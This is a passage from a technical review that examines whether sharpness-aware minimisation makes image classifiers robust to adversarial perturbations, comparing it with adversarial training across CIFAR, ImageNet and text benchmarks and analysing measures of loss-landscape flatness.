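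In one experiment looking for non-robust features in real images, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they altered an unrelated image until its activations in the network's last hidden layer matched those of the original, then gave it the original's label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good clean and robust accuracy on the normal test set. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network to rebuild the images, the newly trained network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

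In another experiment, they made a small adversarial change to each training image so that an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images still classified normal test images well, so the invisible changes must contain patterns that correlate with the target class in normal images.

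Non-robust features need not be the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite adversarial examples, constructed by Nakkiran, that do not exploit such features. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes later work in which non-robust features helped in supervised learning but performed poorly in self-supervised and transfer learning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. SAM could therefore make networks more robust without changing which features they use.

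### What SAM does to the strong feature

Zhang and colleagues analyse a linear classifier on the data of Tsipras and colleagues, with n weak features. They measure robustness by the robust-feature weight W, which is the weight on x₁ divided by the sum of the weights on the weak features. Standard training and adversarial training, each carried out perfectly, give

$$W_{\text{standard}} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n\eta}, \qquad W_{\text{AT}} = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2n(\eta-\varepsilon)}$$

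The first formula is the usual rule for combining evidence. The strong feature changes the log-odds of the label by ln(p/(1−p)), while each unit of a weak feature changes them by 2η. An attack of size ε cuts the weak features' means to η − ε, so adversarial training counts them for less. For SAM with a small radius ρ, Zhang and colleagues derive

$$W_{\text{SAM}} \approx W_{\text{standard}}\left(1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2\right)$$

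With p = 0.95, n = 100, η = 0.1, and both ε and ρ equal to 0.05, the formulas give these values:

| Training | Robust-feature weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with every weak feature moved 0.05 the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1472 | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| SAM | 0.1475 | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Adversarial | 0.2944 | 95.1% | 95.0% |

Adversarial training doubles the weight on the strong feature, while SAM raises it by about 0.17%, which adds about 0.01 percentage points of robust accuracy. SAM would match adversarial training if ⅔ρ² equalled 1, at a radius ρ of about 1.22, but the formula assumes a small radius and doesn't apply there.

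The table probably understates the gap. Zhang and colleagues leave x₁ out of the attack because a small change cannot flip its sign, but a linear classifier uses the value of x₁, not just its sign. If the attacker can also move x₁ by 0.05, the best defence in this example is to ignore the weak features.

SAM puts slightly more weight on x₁ because it guards against changes in either direction, and accuracy falls more slowly when that weight is too high than when it is too low. In this example, the flatter setting is also the more robust one. With each weak feature's weight set to 1, the best weight on x₁ is 14.7. Raising it by 10 lowers clean accuracy from 96.0% to 95.3%, because the classifier comes to depend on x₁ alone, which is right 95% of the time. Lowering it by 10 cuts accuracy to 91.8%, because the weak features alone are right only 84% of the time.

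### How far the calculation can be trusted

The size of the effect depends on how the weights are scaled. In their proof, Zhang and colleagues fix every weak feature's weight at 1 and let SAM move only the weight on x₁. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by the same positive number leaves its decisions and W unchanged, but it changes how large a radius of 0.05 is relative to the weights. On the paper's scale, 0.05 is 0.3% of the weight on x₁. If all the weights were divided by 100, it would be 34%.

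The effect would disappear if training could change the scale of the weights. The loss in this analysis is the share of wrong answers, which depends only on the direction of the weights. Training with SAM could therefore keep the same W as standard training and scale up all the weights until a perturbation of any fixed radius was negligible. A penalty on the size of the weights would prevent this, but the proof sets that penalty to zero.

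The proof also mistakenly replaces a factor of e^(−w²/2n), where w is the weight on x₁, with e^(−w²), which exaggerates the difference between the two sides of the optimum. With the correct factor, SAM still favours the strong feature, but the weight grows by a factor of only about 1 + ρ²/(3n). In the example, this is 1.000008 instead of 1.0017. An exact calculation, without the small-radius approximation, shows that SAM would need a radius of about 20 to match adversarial training, which is larger than the weight on x₁ itself.

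The theorems also cover only attacks with ε below η, which are too small to reverse the weak features on average. For attacks of at least 2η, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a standard linear classifier can have over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training reaches an accuracy of p on both. They concluded that useful robustness in that setting requires adversarial training.

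The model therefore supports the claim that guarding against weight changes can favour a robust feature when the weights have a fixed scale, but it does not estimate the size of this effect in deep networks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not apply directly to networks with several layers, though they expect the insight to carry over. On CIFAR-10, they found that SAM's accuracy under AutoAttack with a small perturbation budget was up to about 27 percentage points higher than SGD's, a far larger gain than this formula can explain.

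### Evidence that SAM favours weaker features

Other researchers have studied how SAM changes a network, mostly to explain its accuracy on ordinary data. None of their accounts predicts adversarial robustness, and two of them suggest that SAM may sometimes favour the wrong features.

Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM holds back features the network has already learned well, which lets it learn the others better. They used datasets in which two features predict the label. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, these were hair colour and gender. After training, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's last hidden layer and measured its error in predicting each feature on data where the two were unrelated. The error for gender, the harder feature, was 20.9% after SGD and 15.1%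 after SAM. For hair colour, it was 10.9% after SGD and 8.7% after SAM. SAM also lowered the harder feature's error on three other datasets, by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points.

Their explanation works even if SAM perturbs only the last layer. Suppose a network scores the right label for an example by adding an easy feature with value 3 and a hard feature with value 1, each with weight 1, for a total of 4.

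- With ρ = 0.5, SAM's weight change lowers the easy feature's weight to 0.53 and the hard feature's to 0.84, because the easy feature contributes more to the gradient.
- The update to the earlier layers uses these changed weights, so it puts relatively more effort into the hard feature.
- The score falls from 4 to 2.4. The example now looks less well learned, and it counts about 4.5 times as much in the update.

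Springer and colleagues tested the two effects separately and together on artificial data with a simple linear feature and a harder spiral one. Each effect improved how well the network learned the spiral feature, and the two combined improved it as much as the last-layer version of SAM did.

How sharpness-aware minimisation affects robustness to attack depends on which features are hard to learn. A face's gender shows in large parts of the image, so a network that learns it better may not become easier to fool. In the data of Tsipras and colleagues, however, the strong feature is the easy one. Holding it back would push the classifier towards the weak features, which is the opposite of the effect in Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

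Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, reach a similar result mathematically and show that it depends on the network's depth. They study linear networks in which each input value passes through its own chain of weights, one per layer. The coefficient on that input value is the product of the weights in its chain. For a network with one layer and classes that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, they prove that SAM ends up with weights in the same direction as ordinary gradient descent, whatever the radius. SAM then has no lasting preference for any feature. (This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose classes overlap and whose loss is different.)

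With two layers, SAM can rely on the smaller input values first. Moon and colleagues analyse a single training example with input values μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Once they remove a factor that affects only the speed of training, the coefficient on μⱼ grows at the rate

$$r_j = 2\mu_j\left(1 - \frac{\rho\,\mu_j}{N}\right)$$

where N is the length of the gradient after the same adjustment, and increases as the weights grow. Take an input of (1, 2) and ρ = 1. Gradient descent has ρ = 0, so its rates are 2 and 4 and the larger value always gains. Under SAM with N = 2.5, the rates are 1.2 and 0.8, so the smaller value gains. The rates are equal at N = 3, and beyond that the larger value grows faster. If the starting weights are too small, all the coefficients shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. If they are large enough, the larger value leads from the start.

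The order matters for robustness. A linear classifier withstands an ℓ∞ attack until the budget exceeds its margin divided by the sum of its absolute weights. On the input (1, 2), a classifier that uses only the larger value withstands any budget below 2, while one that uses only the smaller value fails at 1. If SAM training succeeds and its direction converges, it reaches the same direction as gradient descent, which is the more robust one here. But practical training always stops after a finite time, and a network stopped early may still rely on the smaller value.

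Moon and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and made heat maps of the pixels that most influenced each decision. The networks trained with SAM relied relatively more on faint and background pixels than those trained with gradient descent. Tsipras and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with adversarial training on the same digits. Their robust linear classifier gave no weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the standard one did. Heat maps are a rough guide, and the two studies used different kinds of network, but the comparison does not support the idea that SAM and adversarial training select the same features.

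### Smaller outputs and lower-rank features

The remaining two accounts concern the size and variety of the signals inside a network. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* traces SAM's benefit to the network's Jacobian, the gradient of its outputs with respect to its weights. With 30% of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong, the best test accuracy was 52.5% with SGD, 69.5% with full SAM and 69.2% when SAM perturbed only the Jacobian.

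For a two-layer linear network, the paper shows that perturbing the Jacobian is roughly the same as adding a penalty on the hidden signals and the last layer's weights. The penalty keeps the network's outputs small, so correctly labelled images keep contributing to the updates after the network has learned them, and wrongly labelled images dominate less. In the deep network, adding such a penalty to SGD raised accuracy to 60.8%, achieving about half of SAM's gain. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) extends the analysis to individual gradient components and finds that SAM reduces some of them, which slows the memorising of wrong labels.

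A smaller Jacobian would not by itself make a network harder to fool, even if it limited the input gradients as small weight gradients do in Ma and Ying's inequality. Halving the last layer's weights and biases halves the input gradient of every score, but it also halves the gaps between the scores. The network makes the same decisions, and the smallest input change that fools it stays the same size. The Jacobian account would predict robustness only if SAM reduced the input gradients proportionally more than the gaps, and the label-noise experiments did not test whether it does.

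In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found that SAM makes a network's hidden signals vary in fewer directions. They defined feature rank as the number of directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in a layer's signals across many images. Halfway through one large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the rank was 387 with standard training and 250 with SAM. The rank fell in nearly all the networks they compared. The one exception was a different kind of network, where the rank three-quarters of the way through rose from 301 to 477. In a simple two-layer network, the rank fell partly because SAM switched off many of the hidden units entirely.

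Low-rank features are compatible with the finding that SAM learns more features well, since a network can represent hair colour and gender in two directions out of hundreds. But low rank does not seem to explain why SAM works. As ρ increased, the rank kept falling, while test error fell and then rose. Directly forcing networks to have low-rank features did not improve accuracy on new data.

Low rank also does not imply robustness, because Andriushchenko and colleagues measured it on ordinary images, and an attacker can use other inputs. Suppose a network's score is x₁ + 100x₂, and x₂ is zero in every ordinary input. Ordinary inputs then vary only along x₁, so their rank is 1. An attacker who raises x₂ by 0.01 still changes the score by 1.

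## How much robustness does sharpness-aware minimisation give on its own?

SAM makes a network noticeably more robust to very small input changes. It protects much less than adversarial training does, and the protection shrinks quickly as the allowed change grows. Most of the evidence comes from two overlapping groups, Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, so their results are not independent.

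Both groups trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, for 100 passes over CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They used weight radii from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.5 in some later tests, all at least twice SAM's usual 0.05. Each result is the average of three runs, with standard deviations below 0.5 percentage points. Wei and colleagues attacked the networks with ten-step PGD, and Zhang and colleagues added AutoAttack and several other attacks.

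The main AutoAttack tests used an ℓ₂ budget of 32/255 (about 0.125), a quarter of the usual 0.5. An attacker who spread this budget evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image would change each value by about 0.6 on its scale from 0 to 255.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Zhang and colleagues obtained the following accuracies, where "robust" means under AutoAttack at that budget:

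| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 95.5% | 48.1% | 78.8% | 20.2% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 95.4% | 47.8% | 78.7% | 22.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ₂ budget 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

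With ρ = 0.4, SAM raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 20.1 points over SGD, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 53.1 points, so SAM achieved about 38% of that gain. On CIFAR-100, SAM gained 14.0 points and adversarial training gained 46.1, so SAM achieved about 30%.

The smallest radius, 0.1, gave more than half of SAM's gain on each dataset. Larger radii mostly improved robust accuracy further, but clean accuracy peaked at ρ = 0.2, so the best radius for clean accuracy is not the best for robustness. A network trained with the usual radius of 0.05 would probably gain less than the table shows.

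Zhang and colleagues open their paper with a rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 3.4% with Adam to 25.4% with SAM. Adam is a common training method that adapts the step size for each weight. SGD is the more natural baseline, because standard SAM is an SGD step with a different gradient. SGD scored 11.4%, so the choice of baseline accounts for more than a third of the 22-point rise.

Some of the figures also conflict. For SAM with ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, the main results list a robust accuracy of 47.8%, but a comparison of SAM variants lists 57.8%. The lower figure is almost certainly right. AutoAttack is a stronger test than plain PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than the 53.5% this network scored under ten-step PGD at the same budget.

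The same comparison gives 58.4% for ρ = 0.5, which the main results do not include. The gain of up to 27 points over SGD depends on that figure. The 20-point gain at ρ = 0.4 is more reliable because both sets of results give 51.8% for that radius.

Results for adaptive SAM (ASAM), a variant, hint at how robust SAM is at smaller radii. ASAM scales each weight's change by the size of the weight and needs a radius about ten times SAM's for a comparable effect, so ρ = 0.5 in ASAM corresponds roughly to SAM's usual setting. At that radius, ASAM had a robust accuracy of 44.2%, about the same as SAM with ρ = 0.1.

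### Other networks and tasks

On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.5% with SGD, 10.4% with SAM and 32.8% with ℓ₂ adversarial training. SAM closed about 26% of the gap between SGD and adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 57.4% for SGD and 41.6% for adversarial training.

The gains were smaller on the other two architectures that Zhang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. SAM raised a wide residual network's robust accuracy from 39.6% to 42.0% and a vision transformer's from 21.3% to 24.2%. Adversarial training reached 79.7% and 51.9% respectively, so SAM closed only 6% and 9% of the gap to adversarial training.

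These comparisons are less reliable than the main ones because the budget for the wide network and the transformer is unclear. The caption gives it as 1/255, but the SGD and SAM scores for PreActResNet-18 match those from the ℓ₂ tests at 32/255, while its adversarial training score does not. That SAM score is for ρ = 0.1, which gained 11.9 points. If the wide network was also trained with ρ = 0.1, its gain was only a fifth as large.

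Large radii can also reduce clean accuracy on bigger datasets. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet and obtained clean accuracy of 69.8% with SGD, 70.3% with SAM at ρ = 0.05 and 67.9% with SAM at ρ = 0.3. The CIFAR experiments therefore do not show that a radius large enough to help against attacks will preserve clean accuracy on other datasets.

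Zhang and colleagues also tested semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image. The usual score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes. On VOC2012, a set of everyday photographs, SAM with ρ = 0.05 raised the score from 37.7 to 40.4 under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. It also raised the score without an attack from 66.9 to 68.6, so better ordinary performance may explain much of the gain under attack. Adversarial training at the same budget scored 50.2 under attack and 50.8 without one.

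SAM did best relative to adversarial training on text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked it by replacing words in the reviews. One attack succeeded 22.7% of the time after ordinary training and 17.1% after SAM. For a stronger attack, the rates were 84.1% and 74.5%. Clean accuracy was about 84% with both training methods.

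Adding examples from one of these attacks to the training data protected slightly better than SAM against that attack, but worse against the other. This version of adversarial training is weaker than the one used on images because it does not search for new worst-case examples at every training step.

### Larger budgets

The tests of SAM stop far below the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues went no higher than an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 on CIFAR, and Wei and colleagues no higher than 2/255. Even the step from 1/255 to 2/255 removed most of SAM's advantage under PGD:

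| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | SGD | SAM, ρ = 0.4 | Adversarial training at 8/255 | Share of the gap that SAM closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 39.6% | 56.1% | 81.5% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.9% | 15.6% | 78.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100, 1/255 | 13.6% | 28.3% | 55.1% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100, 2/255 | 1.7% | 6.5% | 50.4% | 10% |

Smaller radii gave almost no gain in robustness. SAM with ρ = 0.1 reached 9.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, half a percentage point more than SGD.

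Under ℓ₂ PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, the SGD network's accuracy was 76.1% at a budget of 16/255 and 51.7% at 32/255, while the SAM network's was 64.4% at 32/255. By linear interpolation, the SGD network would have had that same 64.4% accuracy at about 24/255, so an attacker needed a change roughly a third larger to do the same damage to the SAM network. This margin helps when the budget is close to the distance at which ordinary networks fail. An ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 already cut the SGD network's accuracy to 8.9%, so a margin of this size would make little difference at 8/255.

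Transfer attacks provide an indirect test at 8/255. In these attacks, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a source network they control and uses them against a target network they can't inspect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one above, used SAM-trained networks as sources in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. They count a transfer as successful only if the altered image fools both networks.

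On CIFAR-10, at the standard budget of 8/255, 99.6% of the adversarial images built on a SAM network with PGD fooled one target network, DenseNet-121. If the reported rate counts only images that also fool the SAM network, as the definition requires, then the SAM network misclassified at least 99.6% of the images in that test, and its robust accuracy was close to zero.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, similarly found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without robust training to below 0.1. The study used a milder attack for its main comparison because AutoAttack left too little difference between the models.

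### Comparison with weak adversarial training

The adversarially trained networks in the main comparison were trained at an ℓ₂ budget of 128/255, four times the test budget of 32/255. Training at the larger budget lowered their clean accuracy without making them more robust at the smaller one. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues found that networks trained at ℓ₂ budgets from 16/255 to 128/255 all had robust accuracies between 57.2% and 57.9% at 32/255, while their clean accuracy fell from 74.3% to 64.2% as the training budget rose.

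The weakest of these settings is the appropriate comparison for SAM. Compared with SGD, it lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and raised robust accuracy by 46.5 points. SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised clean accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy by 14.0 points. SAM's clean accuracy was therefore 4.4 points higher than that of weak adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was 32.5 points lower. Raising ρ to 0.5 narrowed both differences slightly, giving 77.8% clean and 30.1% robust accuracy.

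On CIFAR-10, weak adversarial training had almost no cost in clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues measured these accuracies under PGD:

| Training | Clean | ℓ₂, 32/255 | ℓ∞, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.6% | 51.7% | 8.9% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 56.3% | 9.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 64.4% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ₂ budget 16/255 | 94.5% | 84.5% | 61.7% |

The clean accuracies of SGD, SAM with ρ = 0.4 and weak adversarial training are within 0.2 points of one another, a gap that variation between runs might explain. Under attack, weak adversarial training beat SAM by 20 points at the smaller budget and 46 points at the larger one, although both budgets were bigger than the one it was trained on.

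Both groups conclude that SAM can replace adversarial training when clean accuracy matters most. The CIFAR-100 results support this for someone who cannot accept any loss of clean accuracy, since every adversarially trained network there had lower clean accuracy than the SGD-trained one. The case is weaker on CIFAR-10, because SAM has the best clean accuracy at small radii, where its robustness is lowest. Raising ρ to 0.4 improves robustness but loses that advantage, and weak adversarial training would give much more robustness to someone who can run the extra computation.

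SAM matched weak adversarial training against one attack, Pixle, which rearranges pixels and so can change individual values by a large amount. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under Pixle was 1.8% with SGD, 5.4% with SAM at ρ = 0.4, 8.1% with SAM at ρ = 0.5, and 5.7% with the weakest ℓ₂ adversarial training. Training on small changes to every pixel gives little protection against such an attack. All of these accuracies are too low to be useful in practice.

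### Are the attacks failing?

A network can also appear robust because its gradients mislead the attacker. If SAM had this effect, AutoAttack should have reduced the SAM network's accuracy much more than the SGD network's, relative to PGD. Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks at the ℓ₂ budget of 32/255:

- On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 41.5% under PGD to 31.7% under AutoAttack for SGD, and from 58.6% to 51.8% for SAM with ρ = 0.4. SAM's advantage grew from 17.1 to 20.1 points.
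- On CIFAR-100, it fell from 17.0% to 11.4% for SGD and from 31.8% to 25.4% for SAM. SAM's advantage shrank slightly, from 14.8 to 14.0 points.

PGD therefore overestimated the robustness of both networks by similar amounts. For the network with ℓ₂ adversarial training, the two attacks gave the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and differed by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100.

AutoAttack guards against both hidden gradients and badly scaled scores, so neither is likely to explain SAM's gain. SAM also changes only the training procedure, so the finished network has no extra component, such as a filter or a source of random noise, that could interfere with an attack.

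SAM also helps against StAdv, a different kind of attack that bends an image slightly, moving its pixels without changing their colours much. With ρ = 0.4, SAM raised accuracy under StAdv from 35.2% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.5% to 29.4% on CIFAR-100.

Transfer attacks give further evidence that the gradients are informative. Adversarial examples built on SAM networks are unusually effective against other networks, which would be unlikely if the gradients pointed in useless directions. Gubri and colleagues built attacks on 50-layer networks and used them against ten targets at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 56.1% with an SGD source and 85.5% with a SAM source at ρ = 0.3. On ImageNet, the rates were 17.8% and 48.8%.

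Zhang, Hu and colleagues also found, on CIFAR-10, that adversarial examples transfer better from source networks trained with SAM. At 8/255, replacing a standard source network with a SAM-trained one raised the attack success rate from 71.4% to 94.1% against a VGG-16 and from 79.9% to 97.5% against a ResNet-50. They attribute this partly to input gradients, whose directions match those of other networks more closely after SAM than after standard training. SAM can therefore also help attackers by giving them better source networks.

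The same group measured how sharply the loss curves as the input changes, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input. SAM generally reduced this curvature, as expected if flatness in the weights carries over to the inputs. But methods that directly penalise the input gradient reduced it much more, especially on CIFAR-10, and the group describes the carry-over from weights to inputs as "somewhat marginal". A small flattening of the input loss landscape would fit the attack results, where SAM gave a clear gain at tiny perturbation budgets and almost none at ordinary ones.

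### An independent test

In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the PGD tests of SAM with ρ = 0.4 while evaluating their own variant. They note that neither earlier paper states the attack's step size, so they took it from the published code.

The step size may explain a conflict between the two earlier papers. Both groups used ten-step PGD on the same type of network, with an ℓ₂ budget of 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues reported 51.7% for SGD and 64.4% for SAM, a gap of 12.7 points. Zhang and colleagues reported 41.5% and 58.6%, a gap of 17.1 points.

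Wang and colleagues measured SAM's accuracy under PGD as 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on CIFAR-100, within 0.2 points of Wei and colleagues' results. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, the two groups' results were within a point of each other on both datasets. A separate group has therefore reproduced SAM's accuracy under PGD. However, Wang and colleagues did not test SGD or run AutoAttack, so estimates of SAM's advantage over SGD still come only from the two overlapping groups.

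The SAM variant LE-SAM sets the size of the weight change at each step so that the predicted rise in the loss stays constant. It scored 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than SAM in the four tests, a small gain compared with the gap of at least 20 points between SAM and weak adversarial training.

### Corrupted and unusual images

Robustness can also mean accuracy on images that differ from the training data for reasons other than an attack. Zhang and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. They report average accuracies of 34.9% for SGD, 32.6% for SAM with ρ = 0.3 and 15.7% for ℓ∞ adversarial training, and conclude that SAM is far better than adversarial training on corrupted images.

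These figures are too strange to use. The adversarially trained network classified 84.5% of clean images correctly, but supposedly only 16.1% after a moderate change in brightness, where random guessing would give 10%. The figures agree with the detailed results in the paper's appendix, so they are not a simple misprint.

The figures are still implausible if read as error rates. The SGD network would then have an error of 63.7% on brightness changes, by far its worst result, and the adversarially trained network would be more accurate in fog (87.5%) than on clean images. One possible explanation is a mistake in loading or scaling the corrupted images. Even if the figures are correct as reported, standard SAM scores below SGD.

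More plausible measurements show a small benefit. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) compared SGD and SAM on a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. SAM raised accuracy from 76.7% to 77.5% on the ordinary test images and from 20.6% to 22.1% on a set of sketches. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, it raised accuracy from 20.0% to 20.8%. These gains are about the size of SAM's usual improvement in clean accuracy, and much smaller than its gains against tiny adversarial changes on CIFAR.

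## Does sharpness-aware minimisation find flat minima, and by what measure?

SAM usually lowers the raw curvature of the loss, but its minima are often sharper than those of ordinary training when sharpness is adjusted for the size of the weights. The difference matters for robustness because raw curvature can change greatly without changing the network's response to an attack.

### Why raw curvature is ambiguous

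In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that a flat minimum and a sharp one can represent the same function. They used the rescaling described earlier, in which one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink by the same factor. This preserves every output of a ReLU network but changes the slopes and curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. If a layer's weights grow tenfold, the slopes with respect to those weights shrink to a tenth and the curvature to a hundredth.

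The small two-layer network used earlier to illustrate Ma and Ying's inequality shows the effect. Its first-layer matrix is diag(2, 1), its output weights are (1, 1), and it fits its one example, the input (1, 1), exactly. The trace of the Hessian is 9, of which 4 comes from the first layer and 5 from the output weights. Now multiply the first layer by 10 and divide the output weights by 10:

- The hidden signals become 20 and 10, and the output is still 3.
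- The input gradient is still (2, 1), so an attack does the same damage as before.
- The first layer's share of the trace falls from 4 to 0.04.
- The output weights' share rises from 5 to 20² + 10² = 500.

The trace rises from 9 to about 500, although the function has not changed. If the first layer is multiplied by a, the trace is 4/a² + 5a², which has no upper limit but is never below 8.94. The original network, with a trace of 9, was therefore already almost as flat as rescaling can make it.

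Other definitions of flatness have similar problems. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined it by the size of the region around a minimum where the error stays roughly constant. Dinh and colleagues proved that this region has infinite volume for every minimum of a two-layer ReLU network, except trivial minima where a layer's weights are all zero.

The worst loss within a fixed radius, which is close to what SAM minimises, also depends on the scaling. If we shrink the small network's first layer to a total length of 0.05 and enlarge the output weights to compensate, a weight change of length 0.05 can erase the first layer, which takes the output from 3 to 0 and raises the loss to 4.5. In the original network, a change of the same length raises the loss by only about 0.01. SAM can therefore lower its objective partly by rebalancing the layers, which does not change the network's decisions.

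*Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the gradient too, so the same objection applies to any training method that follows the gradient.

### Measures that adjust for the size of the weights

One repair is to limit each weight's change relative to the weight's own size. *ASAM* (2021) builds this into training, and the matching measure is adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in the loss under such a limit:

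$$S(w) = \max_{\|v/|w|\,\|\le\rho} L(w+v) - L(w)$$

Here v/|w| divides each weight's change by the size of that weight. An average-case version averages over random changes instead of taking the worst one. At a minimum and for a small radius ρ, it is about (ρ²/2) Σ wⱼ²Hⱼⱼ, where Hⱼⱼ is the curvature along weight j. In the small network, the sum is 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10 in both scalings, because each weight's growth cancels the fall in its slope.

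Adjusting a flatness measure only for the size of whole layers is not enough. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) notes that rescaling single neurons can still change some measures. Adaptive sharpness covers this case because it adjusts for each weight separately.

The Fisher–Rao norm uses gradients instead of curvature. It multiplies each weight by its slope, adds up the products for each training example, and takes the root mean square over the examples:

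$$\|w\|_{\text{FR}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w\cdot\nabla_w L(w;x_i,y_i)\big)^2}$$

This measures how fast the loss on a typical example changes when all the weights are scaled up by the same factor. Relative sharpness, which is measured at the last layer, also corrects for the size of the weights.

The useful quantity for robustness is the first layer's share of the trace multiplied by ‖W₁‖², which already appears in the derivation of Ma and Ying's inequality. In the small network, this product is 4 × 4 = 16 before rescaling and 0.04 × 400 = 16 after, so it gives the same bound on the input gradient, 2.83, in both cases.

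None of this removes the effect of confidence. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, warn that once a network classifies all its training data correctly, adaptive sharpness keeps falling towards zero as the scores grow. The Fisher–Rao norm has the same weakness. In a two-class ReLU network without biases, increasing the gap between the scores from 5 to 10 cuts an example's contribution to the norm, before squaring, by a factor of about 74. The network's decisions stay the same, and so does the smallest input change that fools it. Andriushchenko and colleagues correct for this by dividing each image's scores by their standard deviation across the classes.

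### SAM's effect on raw curvature

Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive a limit on how sharp a minimum can be if SAM is to stay there. They call a minimum linearly stable if SAM, started close enough to it, keeps the expected loss within a constant multiple of its starting value. Random batches jolt the weights at every step, and the jolts raise the loss more where the curvature is high. SAM's detour to w + v amplifies the jolts along steep directions, so it cannot settle where the curvature is too high. Deng and Pang's bound on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is

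$$\lambda_{\max} \le \sqrt[3]{\frac{b\,\Gamma}{2\rho\,\eta^2}}$$

where b is the batch size, η the learning rate and Γ an upper limit on the average length of the gradient. Raising ρ from 0.05 to 0.4, the largest radius in Zhang and colleagues' main tests, would halve the bound if everything else stayed the same.

The proof assumes a squared loss, an exact fit and a network that behaves linearly near the minimum. It also assumes that the gradients for individual images are much larger than their average. The bound becomes infinite at ρ = 0, where SAM reduces to SGD, so it does not by itself show that SAM finds flatter minima.

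To test the prediction, Deng and Pang trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, using two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 radii. In all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, the largest eigenvalue tended to fall as the radius grew, and 49 of the correlations were statistically significant. In a direct comparison on an 18-layer network, the largest eigenvalue was 43% lower with SAM (166.6) than with SGD (290.5).

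These measurements are of raw curvature, so they do not show whether the minimum is flatter relative to the size of the weights. If SAM cut the curvature by 43% but also made all the weights 50% larger, curvature times squared weight size would rise by 28%, since 0.57 × 1.5² is about 1.28.

When Deng and Pang pooled all the settings, accuracy was higher where the bound on curvature was looser, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 for each architecture. The settings with the strongest predicted push towards flatness were therefore not the most accurate. One likely reason is that very large radii and learning rates disrupt training.

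### SAM's effect on scale-invariant measures

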